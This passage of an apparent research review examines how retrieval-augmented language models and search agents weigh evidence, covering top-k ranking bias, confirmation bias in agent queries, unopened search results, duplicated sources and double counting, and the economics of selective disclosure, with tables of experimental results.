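Amirshahi and colleagues report a general pattern in which accuracy is highest for the consistent version of a question, lower for the neutral version and lowest for the inconsistent version. This order holds in most of their comparisons. The exceptions include the second row above and the 22 questions about COVID-19, on which GPT-4.1 without documents scored 90.8% for both the consistent and the inconsistent version. The first row has only 27 answers per column, so the fall from 92.5% to 66.7% is a fall from 25 correct answers to 18. Still, an accurate document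 removed most of the difference between the versions. In a complete system, the question's wording may also influence which document the model gets.

### The cut at k

The system passes only the five top-ranked passages to the model, however close the sixth passage's score is to the fifth's. This cutoff can turn a modest difference in average scores into a large w.

Suppose half the pages in a corpus support A and half oppose it. The scores on each side are normally distributed with the same spread, but pages for A average half a standard deviation higher. If the system kept the top 500 of 1,000 pages, a page for A would be about 1.5 times as likely to be kept as a page against. The factor is 2.9 for the top 50 and 4.4 for the top five. At 4.4, the combined likelihood ratio of five passages for A would fall from 1024 to 1 to about 19 to 1. For the top five of 100,000 pages, the factor is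 about 8.

The same bias in the scores therefore does more damage in a large index than in a small one. The exact figures depend on the assumption of normal distributions, since other distributions have different tails. On a question about which little has been published (a data void), the cut excludes hardly any pages, and the problem is who wrote the few available.

Evidence on whether search steps favour machine-written text is thin. Amirshahi and colleagues also split their documents into passages and had a reranker, a model that scores a query and a passage together, choose the best ten for each question. About 92% of the chosen passages on COVID-19 and 94% on general health came from misleading documents written by a language model. Those documents made up 79% and 77% of the two collections, so the reranker favoured them by a factor of roughly three to five, or somewhat more or less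 if their length differed from that of the other documents.

Even this factor is weak evidence about machine-written text in general. Some of the methods that produced the documents started from the question itself and a specified wrong answer. The reranker may have ranked the documents higher because they were tailored to the question, and a human author could have tailored them just as well.

### When a model writes the query

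A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again, so its current guess can affect which evidence it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this by giving the agent a guess. They generated small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, with questions such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one condition, the user said he believed, wrongly, that it was Maren Corvane, but that he wasn't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight calls to a keyword search tool and a document reader.

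Xiao and Yu compared about 200 pairs of runs per model, with and without the wrong hint. They recorded whether the search results included a document contradicting the planted answer, whether the agent opened one, and whether its final answer was correct. The table shows how many percentage points each rate fell when the user gave the hint.

| Model | Counter-evidence in the results | Counter-evidence opened | Correct answers |
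|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0 | 42.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 9.5 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect at any stage, so agents don't have to behave this way. The two GPT models missed the counter-evidence because their queries didn't retrieve it, and Qwen3-Next mostly missed it by not opening documents that its searches had found. The remaining three models usually found and opened the counter-evidence but were still wrong more often, so they failed at reading the evidence rather than selecting it.

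Luna's queries tended to repeat the planted name, and its searches more often returned pages on which support for the planted answer outnumbered opposition. Xiao and Yu warn that their experiment can't separate two explanations. Luna may have favored supporting evidence, or it may have included the name because the user had mentioned it, and the keyword search then ranked documents containing that name first. The retrieved evidence is equally lopsided in both cases. But leaving the name out of the query would fix the second problem, whereas a model that favors support would presumably find other ways to search for it.

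The drop in accuracy may also come from deference to the user. Correct hints generally improved accuracy, and in most conversations a user's guess is some evidence of the right answer. The set-up probably also enlarges the effect, since each search returned at most three very short documents.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the preference for confirming evidence in a task with no search engine, adapted from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit the rule, for up to 45 rounds. A test is compatible if its numbers fit the model's current guess and incompatible if they don't.

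All eleven model configurations proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios of incompatible to compatible tests from 0.14 to 0.72. Configurations that proposed relatively more incompatible tests tended to find the rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts from research on people. One told the model to propose numbers opposite to the last ones in some property, and the other told it to look for two complementary rules at once. On average, the prompts raised the rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%.

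That average matches the six configurations that reason at length before answering. Among the five that answer directly, the first prompt raised the average from about 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%. Confirming tests also don't fully explain failure. When the model Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, but it found the rule more often (41% of the time, against 33% without reasoning).

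A confirming test can also refute a guess. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing even numbers" will try 1, 2, 3 and learn the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that such refutations are less likely in their tests because their hidden rules are generally broad. A confirming web query is less likely to refute a guess, because a search for evidence that A is true will usually find a page that supports A, even if A is false.

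### Which results the model opens

A search result usually appears first as a title and a snippet, a short extract from the page. The model can answer from these or use a step to open the page, so the order of the results and the content of the snippets can determine what it reads.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents three tool calls and a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. When the wrong document came first, models adopted the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with a detectable effect. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs. It never chose the wrong answer in those runs, but chose it in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the right document but still adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time.

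When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence in full and removed the search tool, they detected no order effect in nine of the ten models. This change also removed the effort of opening documents, so the comparison isn't clean.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, looked at snippets in more realistic searches. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. They then gave seven model configurations the same saved list of ten web results for each fact. The share of searches in which a configuration opened no page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. The share also depended on the search tool. GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 9.9% of searches with the saved results, but in 53.6% with its own built-in web search.

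In August 2026, a user asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. In one of those built-in searches, Luna searched PayPal's own website with his name in the query and received 18 results. It opened none of them and answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March.

Across all seven configurations, reading depth went with error rates as follows.

| How far the model read | Outdated answer | Cited page contradicts the answer |
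|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These figures pool strong and weak models, and the least accurate configuration, qwen3-8b, also skipped reading most often. Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between the models rather than the effect of reading. A direct test suggests reading matters too. On 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when Walters and colleagues put the page in its prompt. It opened no page in any of the 14 failures. With qwen3-8b, supplying the page only halved the errors, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

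These failures do not show that retrieval does more harm than good. In every configuration that Walters and colleagues tested, search raised models' accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. These tests favoured search, because the facts had changed since training and the correct page was always available. Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. On the general health questions, GPT-4.1 got 88.9% right unaided when the wording was neutral. Adding one accurate document raised that by about 9 points, while adding one with misinformation lowered it by about 51.

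## Passages that share an origin

Even a retriever with no preference for either side can return five passages that provide only as much evidence as one. The corrections for selection changed the weight of each passage but kept the assumption that authors err independently given the true answer. A newspaper that reprints a wire story violates this assumption because it repeats whatever the agency got right or wrong.

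A second passage in favour of A adds evidence if its author could have concluded the opposite. If A were false, an independent author with a reliability of 0.8 would probably have written against it, so her support counts. A copy of the first passage would have supported A whether or not A was true, so it adds no evidence. Many web pages fall in between, because their authors read an earlier page and checked only part of it.

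*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes how classical Islamic scholars assessed reports about the Prophet Muhammad by recording the chain of people who had passed each report on. A report with several chains could rise a grade, but only if the chains were independent.

### What a partial copy is worth

Suppose that each later passage copies the first with probability 0.5 and otherwise reaches its own conclusion with reliability 0.8. The first passage supports A and has the usual likelihood ratio of 4. A later passage then supports A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if A is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if A is false. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, so five agreeing passages give 4 × 1.5⁴, or about 20 to 1 instead of 1024 to 1. For a copying probability c, the ratio of each later passage is

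$$\text{LR}(c) = \frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.2(1-c)}$$

| Probability that a later passage is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Odds after five for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1024 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.13 | 82 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

A later passage against A keeps its full weight, because it can't be a copy of the first. With c = 0.5, four passages for A followed by one against give odds of only about 3.4 to 1 for A, compared with 64 to 1 if the passages were independent. If the passage against A came first, the other four can't be copies of it, and the odds are again 64 to 1. The reader needs to know which passage was published first, and search results often don't make this clear.

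The calculation also assumes that each author decides separately whether to copy. If it is instead equally likely that all five passages come from one report or that all five are independent, each later passage is still a copy with probability 0.5, but the odds fall to about 5.6 to 1. More agreement can then make A less probable. Three agreeing passages give odds of 6.3 to 1, while ten give 4.5 to 1, because ten independent authors would all be right only about one time in nine, so their agreement is mostly evidence of a common origin.

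Statisticians have a similar result for numerical estimates. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote it from a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. If the errors of k sources are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, the sources are together worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, five sources are worth 1.67, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

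Someone who treats passages with a shared origin as independent ends up overconfident. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) includes a simulation in which sixteen reports come from a single piece of evidence. When the reports were treated as independent, the stated range contained the true value in only 40% of cases. Using information about the reports' origin raised this to 86%. The gap between the two methods closed as the number of independent origins approached sixteen.

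### Why search returns copies together

A retriever typically scores each document separately against the query, as Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) point out in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. Copies of the same text get nearly the same score, so if one reaches the top five, the others tend to as well.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages on a question, and 20 of them are reprints of one story. A reader who picked five pages at random would get two or more reprints less than once in 250 tries. But if that story matches the query best, a search that returns five pages will return five reprints, and 2% of the corpus will supply all the evidence.

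Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took a random sample of 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample was only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. Most groups of copies spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned more than ten.

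### How to recognise a copy

Metales and colleagues compared the sets of five-word sequences in pairs of articles and linked two articles when the sets overlapped by about 60% or more. They classified 150 of the linked pairs. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two of the researchers checked a subset. Of these pairs, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated pieces and 9 were press releases or republished articles. The other 27 shared only standard text such as login notices, which is easy to filter out.

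This method depends on the wording. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers do, by removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the end. When they had three language models reword 200 articles, it caught none. Comparing meaning doesn't easily solve the problem, because two independent reports of one event also mean nearly the same thing. A system that drops similar passages to save space may therefore drop independent confirmations along with the copies.

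Names and numbers are better signs of a shared origin. A rewrite usually keeps the names and figures of the original, while a reporter who covers the same event independently finds other witnesses. Metales and colleagues flagged an article as a copy if more than 60% of its names, figures and quotations appeared in an earlier article. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by the model phi4, or 74% when they asked the model to add invented details, and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, since journalists usually add some facts of their own.

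A detector that misses few copies can still let one through when there are many. If it misses each copy with probability 0.08, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies passes as a separate source is 57%. In practice the misses cluster, which lowers this chance. In ten-article sets of phi4 rewrites, the name-based method let at least one copy through in 15% of cases, compared with the 46% expected if the misses were independent.

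Database researchers look at a source's record instead of its text. Shao and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, *Integrating conflicting data*, on inferring the dependence between sources from their data and weighting their votes accordingly. The central clue is shared errors, because independent sources may agree on the right answer but rarely make the same mistake.

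A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. For example, two sources might each give the founding years of many companies and be right 80% of the time, with a wrong year equally likely to be any of ten. If they are independent, they give the same wrong year with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. If the second source instead copies each year from the first with probability 0.5, this rises to 0.102, so one shared error has a likelihood ratio of about 25 in favour of copying. A shared correct year has a ratio of only 1.125, so it takes more than twenty of them to equal one shared error.

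This method requires knowing which answers are wrong, so researchers have to estimate the copying and the true answers together, as truth discovery does with reliability and the true answers. It also needs many questions that the same sources have answered. It therefore suits databases of flights or companies, but five passages about one medical claim offer almost nothing to compare.

Shared errors can also arise without copying, for example when two authors believe the same popular myth. Pages written by language models make this more likely. Shao and colleagues cite research from 2025 that found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even from different companies. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model adopts a source's error more often if it already found that particular wrong answer plausible. So if one model writes a page and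 a similar model reads it, the second model is least likely to reject the mistakes they share. Such passages are not independent for the purposes of the calculation, and the same is true of false claims that several authors have agreed to publish in their own words.

### What models do with repeated passages

The experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* separate repetition from real agreement. The researchers gave 13 open models a table of facts from a government agency and a conflicting one from social media, the source types the models trusted most and least. They then measured how far adding material to the social media side shifted the probability of the social media answer.

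When the prompt showed the same table twice, once from each of two users, the probability shifted by 33.9 points on average. When it showed one user's table twice, the probability shifted by 30.0 points, although the repeat added no new source. In both cases, all the models switched to the social media answer. When the prompt showed the table once with both users' names above it, the shift was only 6.2 points. The evidence was the same as in the first case, so the models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

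An instruction not to let simple repetition influence the choice reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Fine-tuning worked better. For a small Gemma model, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect from 45.9 to 9.6 points in one comparison. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so these results may overstate the effect for models that reason at length.

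Ross and colleagues cite this finding, but in their own experiment repetition made little difference. They asked four models with 1 to 12 billion parameters 1,900 questions about invented events, and supplied one to five documents that each supported the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6% correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 71.6% with five paraphrases. It answered 87.8% correctly with five documents from different genres, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry.

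These results are compatible with the earlier ones. No document in this experiment contradicted another, so repetition had no conflicting evidence to override. The models mostly failed because they didn't extract the answer, and a second copy of a badly worded passage doesn't help them extract it.

Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but much of it could come from the encyclopedia entry included in every set of five, since the models did best with that genre. Given only an encyclopedia entry, Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly and Gemma 3 12B answered 82.4%, which is more than the 80.1% Gemma reached with all five genres. The encyclopedia figures come from a larger set of 2,756 questions, so the comparison isn't exact. In any case, the experiment measures whether a model can find an answer in its documents, which reveals little about how strongly the model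 should believe that answer.

To test belief directly, Metales and colleagues wrote false claims about invented people, presented them as reports from invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they have one source |
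|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

A model that counted copies properly would have about the same figure in every column. Llama 3.2 came close when the copies carried one outlet's name, but accepted most of the claims when the names differed. Phi4 responded to both the repetition and the names. Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could change little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 0.64 to 0.76 wasn't statistically significant, though the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently.

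In the last column, the two smaller models ignored the note, but Pro went from accepting 76% of the false claims to accepting none, far below its rate for a single report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. One source is weaker evidence than three, but it isn't evidence against a claim, so Pro treated the note as a warning rather than as a count of sources.

The forced choice between true and false probably exaggerates this. When the researchers also allowed "unsure", Pro chose it for every claim with the note. But Pro had already chosen "unsure" for 89% of claims with one report, so the note's effect looks much more sensible with that option. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. These four models are also older than the strongest ones in the next two studies.

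A model that can identify a common origin may not use that information. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The researchers first gave the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

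When asked which addition came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate conversations to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with a drug for asthma and a class of drugs for kidney disease.

These results come from only three medical questions, and repeated attempts at one question mostly measure consistency. Results for the four smaller models were mixed, partly because many of their answers didn't follow the required format. On two further questions, GPT-5.5 made the error in four in five attempts, but in none when it was instructed to group the papers by trial. With that instruction, it still gave credit to the trial that was independent.

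### When counting each source once is wrong

Shao and colleagues show that telling a model to count each source once often makes its answers worse, because two reports from one source are usually not exact copies. Two articles based on the same dataset share its flaws but can differ in their analysis, so the second article still adds some information.

The researchers built artificial cases in which the correct probability could be computed exactly. Each case had a hidden yes/no fact and two sources, each of which produced three reports. Every report was right with probability 0.65. They varied only the correlation between reports from the same source, from 0 (independent) through 0.3 and 0.6 to 1 (copies). The prompt included all of this information, as well as which reports shared a source. The models answered once with the plain reports and once with an instruction to use only the earliest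 report from each source.

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the exact probability to within 0.001 in all but one or two of the 2,976 cases. With it, they followed the rule exactly, and their answers got worse at every correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0, the mean squared error rose from almost zero to 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 in the stated probability.

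Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level, so the instruction sometimes helped it. For three agreeing reports from one source, the table shows how many independent reports they are worth, how many Haiku treated them as, and Haiku's mean squared error.

| Correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth in Haiku's answers | Haiku's error, plain | Haiku's error, counting once |
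|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

The instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error for copies but more than tripled its error for independent reports. The study's two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, overcounted copies even more, treating three identical reports as worth 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

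GPT-6 Luna's answers instead stayed too close to the prior probability given in the prompt. The instruction reduced its error at a correlation of 0, although the model gave the answer the rule required in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the answer was the prior itself. Checking whether a model follows the rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule helps.

Two other changes to the prompt did little. Grouping the reports under their sources barely changed the average error. Adding a note that copies provide no new evidence, but that different reports from one source may, did almost no harm, and its average gain was at most 0.002.

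Taking the majority view of each source's three reports, instead of the earliest report, would reduce the loss from counting each source once by more than half at a correlation of 0, from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues note that keeping the earliest report gives a source's whole vote to whichever report arrives first, and taking the majority view would also remove this weakness.

The strongest models scored near-perfectly when the prompt supplied every number. In a smaller follow-up, the prompt described the level of dependence only in words, without the exact correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus then treated three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones, where the exact value is 1.70. That is still a good estimate, but search results seldom include even a verbal description of dependence.

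## Authors who choose what to reveal

In the earlier examples, the retriever favoured one side regardless of which was right, and authors only made mistakes or copied one another. But many people who write web pages know the answer and want readers to reach a particular conclusion whether or not it is true. Economists usually study such authors under one of two rules. Under verifiable disclosure, an author may withhold facts but can't state false ones, for instance because readers can check them. Under cheap talk, an author can claim anything without penalty, and nobody can check the claims.

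Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, illustrates verifiable disclosure in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). Someone hires a clever arguer to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which the buyer knows is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but if boxes have enough features, any box will have some that suggest a diamond. If the buyer raised her estimate for each feature he mentioned, the arguer could make her believe whatever he liked by listing only those.

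Yudkowsky's answer is that she should update on the fact that this speaker, with his way of choosing what to say, mentioned the stamp. He gives an example with a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the right conclusion could be almost anything. Here are the odds for four ways of choosing the report:

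| How the speaker chose what to report | Odds that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported how they landed | 8 to 1 |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 |
| Reports the first three heads | 1 to 8 |
| Reports every head | 1 to 16 |

### Unravelling, and why it stops

The freedom to hide facts doesn't always help an author. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed this in 1981, and *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) summarises the result. Suppose a company has tested its product and received a score from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't fake one. It wants readers to rate the product as highly as possible. Readers know all of this.

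If every company kept quiet, readers would rate a silent company at the average, 3. A company with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones have a 1, a 2 or a 3, so readers rate them at 2, and a company with a 3 now gains by publishing. That leaves the 1s and 2s with a rating of 1.5, so a company with a 2 publishes as well. Only companies with a 1 have no reason to publish. Readers can work that out, so they end up knowing every score even though no company had to reveal anything. Economists call this unravelling.

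Companies with low scores can stay silent if readers don't know whether a company has a score, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all companies have never run the test. A silent company may then be untested, with an expected score of 3. Readers rate a silent company at about 2.57, so companies with a 1 or a 2 hide their scores and the rest publish. If 90% of companies have run the test, readers rate a silent company at only about 1.71, and only companies with a 1 hide their scores.

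Web authors are often in Dye's situation. Someone who finds no safety data on a supplement maker's site rarely knows whether the maker ran a trial. Even when readers should know that the evidence exists, unravelling is often incomplete. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, cite field studies of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades that found more concealment than the theory predicts. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which readers weren't suspicious enough when results were withheld, so senders gained by hiding bad ones.

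### Five favourable results out of how many?

An author usually has several pieces of evidence and can reveal some of them. Suppose he runs n tests of A. Each favours A with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false, and he publishes five results, all favourable. If he has room for five and always fills it with favourable results when he can, the reader learns only that at least five of the n tests favoured A. The likelihood ratio is then

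$$\text{LR}(n) = \frac{P(\text{at least 5 of } n \text{ favour A} \mid A)}{P(\text{at least 5 of } n \text{ favour A} \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The arithmetic is the same as for a retriever that shows a page against A only after running out of pages for A. The table compares this case with that of an author who has unlimited room and publishes every favourable result.

| Tests run | Room for only five results | Unlimited room, and only five favourable results appear |
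|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1024 to 1 for A | 1024 to 1 for A |
| 10 | 30 to 1 for A | 1 to 1 |
| 20 | 2.7 to 1 for A | about a million to 1 against A |
| 50 | 1.02 to 1 for A | about 10²⁴ to 1 against A |

If A is false but each test still has a 20% chance of favouring it, an author who runs 50 tests should expect ten to favour A, so he can nearly always find five to publish. If an author who wants to support A runs 20 tests and publishes only five, despite having room for them all, the other 15 must have gone against A. A reader therefore needs to know how many tests the author ran and what limited the number he published.

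A rough idea of how many tests the author ran isn't always enough to weigh the published results. The likelihood ratio is 1024 if the author ran five tests and 1.02 if the author ran 50. If both are equally likely, the ratio is 1.35, far below the average of about 513. When A is false, an author who runs five tests almost never gets five favourable results, while one who runs 50 nearly always does, so the published results suggest that the author ran many tests.

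### When selected data inform more than random data

Selection can also make evidence more informative. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare an evaluator who sees a few random measurements with one who sees the same number, selected as the highest from a larger set. The second evaluator knows how large the set was and allows for it. An examiner faces the same choice when she decides whether to ask questions at random or let the candidate choose from a longer list.

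The answer depends on the noise in the measurements. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each measurement adds random noise to it. The evaluator sees either one random measurement or the highest of ten, then decides whether the quantity is 0 or 1. The table shows how often she is wrong if she uses the best rule in each case.

| Noise | One random measurement | Highest of ten |
|---|---|---|
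| Normal | 31% | 19% |
| Exponential | 18% | 31% |

The highest of ten measurements tends to be well above the true value, but she knows the average excess and can subtract it. With normal noise, the highest of ten also varies less than a single measurement (a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1), so true values of 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the highest of ten varies more than a single measurement (1.24 instead of 1).

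Di Tillio and colleagues prove that a larger set of measurements always helps the evaluator when the noise is normal and always hurts her when it is exponential. With normal noise, the highest measurement from an unlimited set would reveal the true value exactly. The Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail than the normal, is the only one for which the size of the set makes no difference.

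All of this requires the evaluator to correct for selection. If she treats the highest of ten normal measurements as a random one and decides that the truth is 1 whenever it exceeds 0.5, she will be wrong about 97.5% of the time when the truth is 0.

Much evidence has a best possible value, such as a passed test or a five-star review. Selected evidence of this kind is worthless if the pool it comes from is large enough. Farina and colleagues study this case with coloured urns. A red urn contains 45% balls marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. A yellow urn has these shares in reverse, so only 10% of its balls are marked A. The sender knows the urn's colour, draws N balls and may show up to K of them. The receiver then estimates the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more the higher the estimate.

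A sender who can show three balls tells the receiver more by picking the best three of ten than by drawing only three and showing them all. Ten draws from a red urn include at least three As about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for a yellow urn, so three As are good evidence that the urn is red. With 50 draws, even a yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so three As are weak evidence. Farina and colleagues measure the information a message carries by the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. For the balls drawn in their experiment, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.69 with three draws, 0.84 with ten and 0.22 with 50.

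### Dropping data to look like a better case

Selective authors may leave some unfavorable evidence in what they publish. Gao studies authors with large datasets who can delete any observations they like, while readers don't know how much data each author started with. In her main result, authors in a bad position delete just enough to make their data look like the complete dataset of an author in a better position.

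In a simplified version, an author has either 250 or 1,000 test results, with equal probability. About 80% of them favour A if A is true, and 20% if it is false. If A is false, an author with 1,000 results has 200 favourable and 800 unfavourable ones. He publishes all the favourable results and 50 of the others. The published results look exactly like the complete record of an author with 250 results when A is true.

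A reader's odds on A should stay even, because the published record is equally likely to be an honest small dataset or a trimmed large one. The 50 unfavourable results in it don't show that the author is honest. If she took the record at face value, she would consider A practically certain, because favourable results outnumber unfavourable ones by 150.

This hurts the honest author with 250 results, because readers doubt his record even though it is complete and truthful. An author with 1,000 results who is right about A can publish them all, and nobody can imitate him, because nobody could have 800 favourable results if A were false. Gao finds that what matters in general is how many observations the author has of the kinds that best distinguish a better case from a worse one. If readers know how much data each author has, imitation fails and unravelling leads authors to reveal everything.

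The ability to run extra experiments in secret can hurt an author who uses it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, may then privately run more, and can choose which of the extra results to reveal. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender could run, and the sender could gain by hiding some of their results, the sender does worse than if he could have promised to run only the first experiment.

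### When a favourable argument counts against its conclusion

If an advocate shows the best evidence he has, the evidence he hasn't shown is no better. In the urn experiment, when a sender draws a single ball and shows a B, the B favours a red urn by 1.25 to 1. If the B is the best of ten balls, it favours a yellow urn by about 127 to 1, because ten draws from a red urn almost always include an A.

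*Biased information as anti-information* (2012) reproduces an online chat with a similar calculation for arguments. Each argument for a claim has a quality score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and a mean of 1.05 if the claim is true or 0.95 if it is false. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. These scores alone would favour the claim by 2.34 to 1. But the other six arguments must all score below 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false. Including them reduces the ratio to 0.40 to 1, so the advocate's four arguments lower the odds that his claim is true.

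If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would support the claim by 1.29 to 1, because he would have left out only two. A reader who knows that an advocate has searched hard should expect stronger arguments from him than from someone who has barely looked.

The page offers this as a rational explanation for the backfire effect, in which people believe something more firmly after reading a correction. It also quotes a 2017 replication that failed to find the effect, so there may be little to explain, though the calculation doesn't depend on whether the effect is real.

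Psychologists have tested a related case, in which a reference letter praises the wrong things. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students to judge whether a fictional applicant, James, should get a place to study mathematics. Some read only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". This lowered their ratings when it came from James's maths teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The same remark raised the ratings further when the teacher had already described James as a clever mathematician.

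They explain this by treating silence as an observation. Suppose the teacher would mention a talent for maths nine times out of ten if James had it, and never if he didn't. A letter that leaves it out is then ten times as likely if James lacks the talent as if he has it. The tutor wouldn't know whether James has the talent, so his silence isn't evidence about it.

The students' estimates of what the teacher or tutor would have written predicted their ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.43. But the experiment was small, and the difference between the teacher and the tutor was significant only on a one-sided test. All but four of the 62 students who read only the weak remark gave estimates that predicted a drop, so the data include few cases that could have contradicted the theory.

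### When interested parties compete

Readers may not need to make such inferences if someone else has a reason to supply the missing evidence. Milgrom and John Roberts showed this in 1986 for a reader who takes everything at face value. She will reach the fully informed decision if, whenever she is about to decide otherwise, some interested party would prefer that decision and can show her all the evidence. Courts rely on a similar idea, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more.

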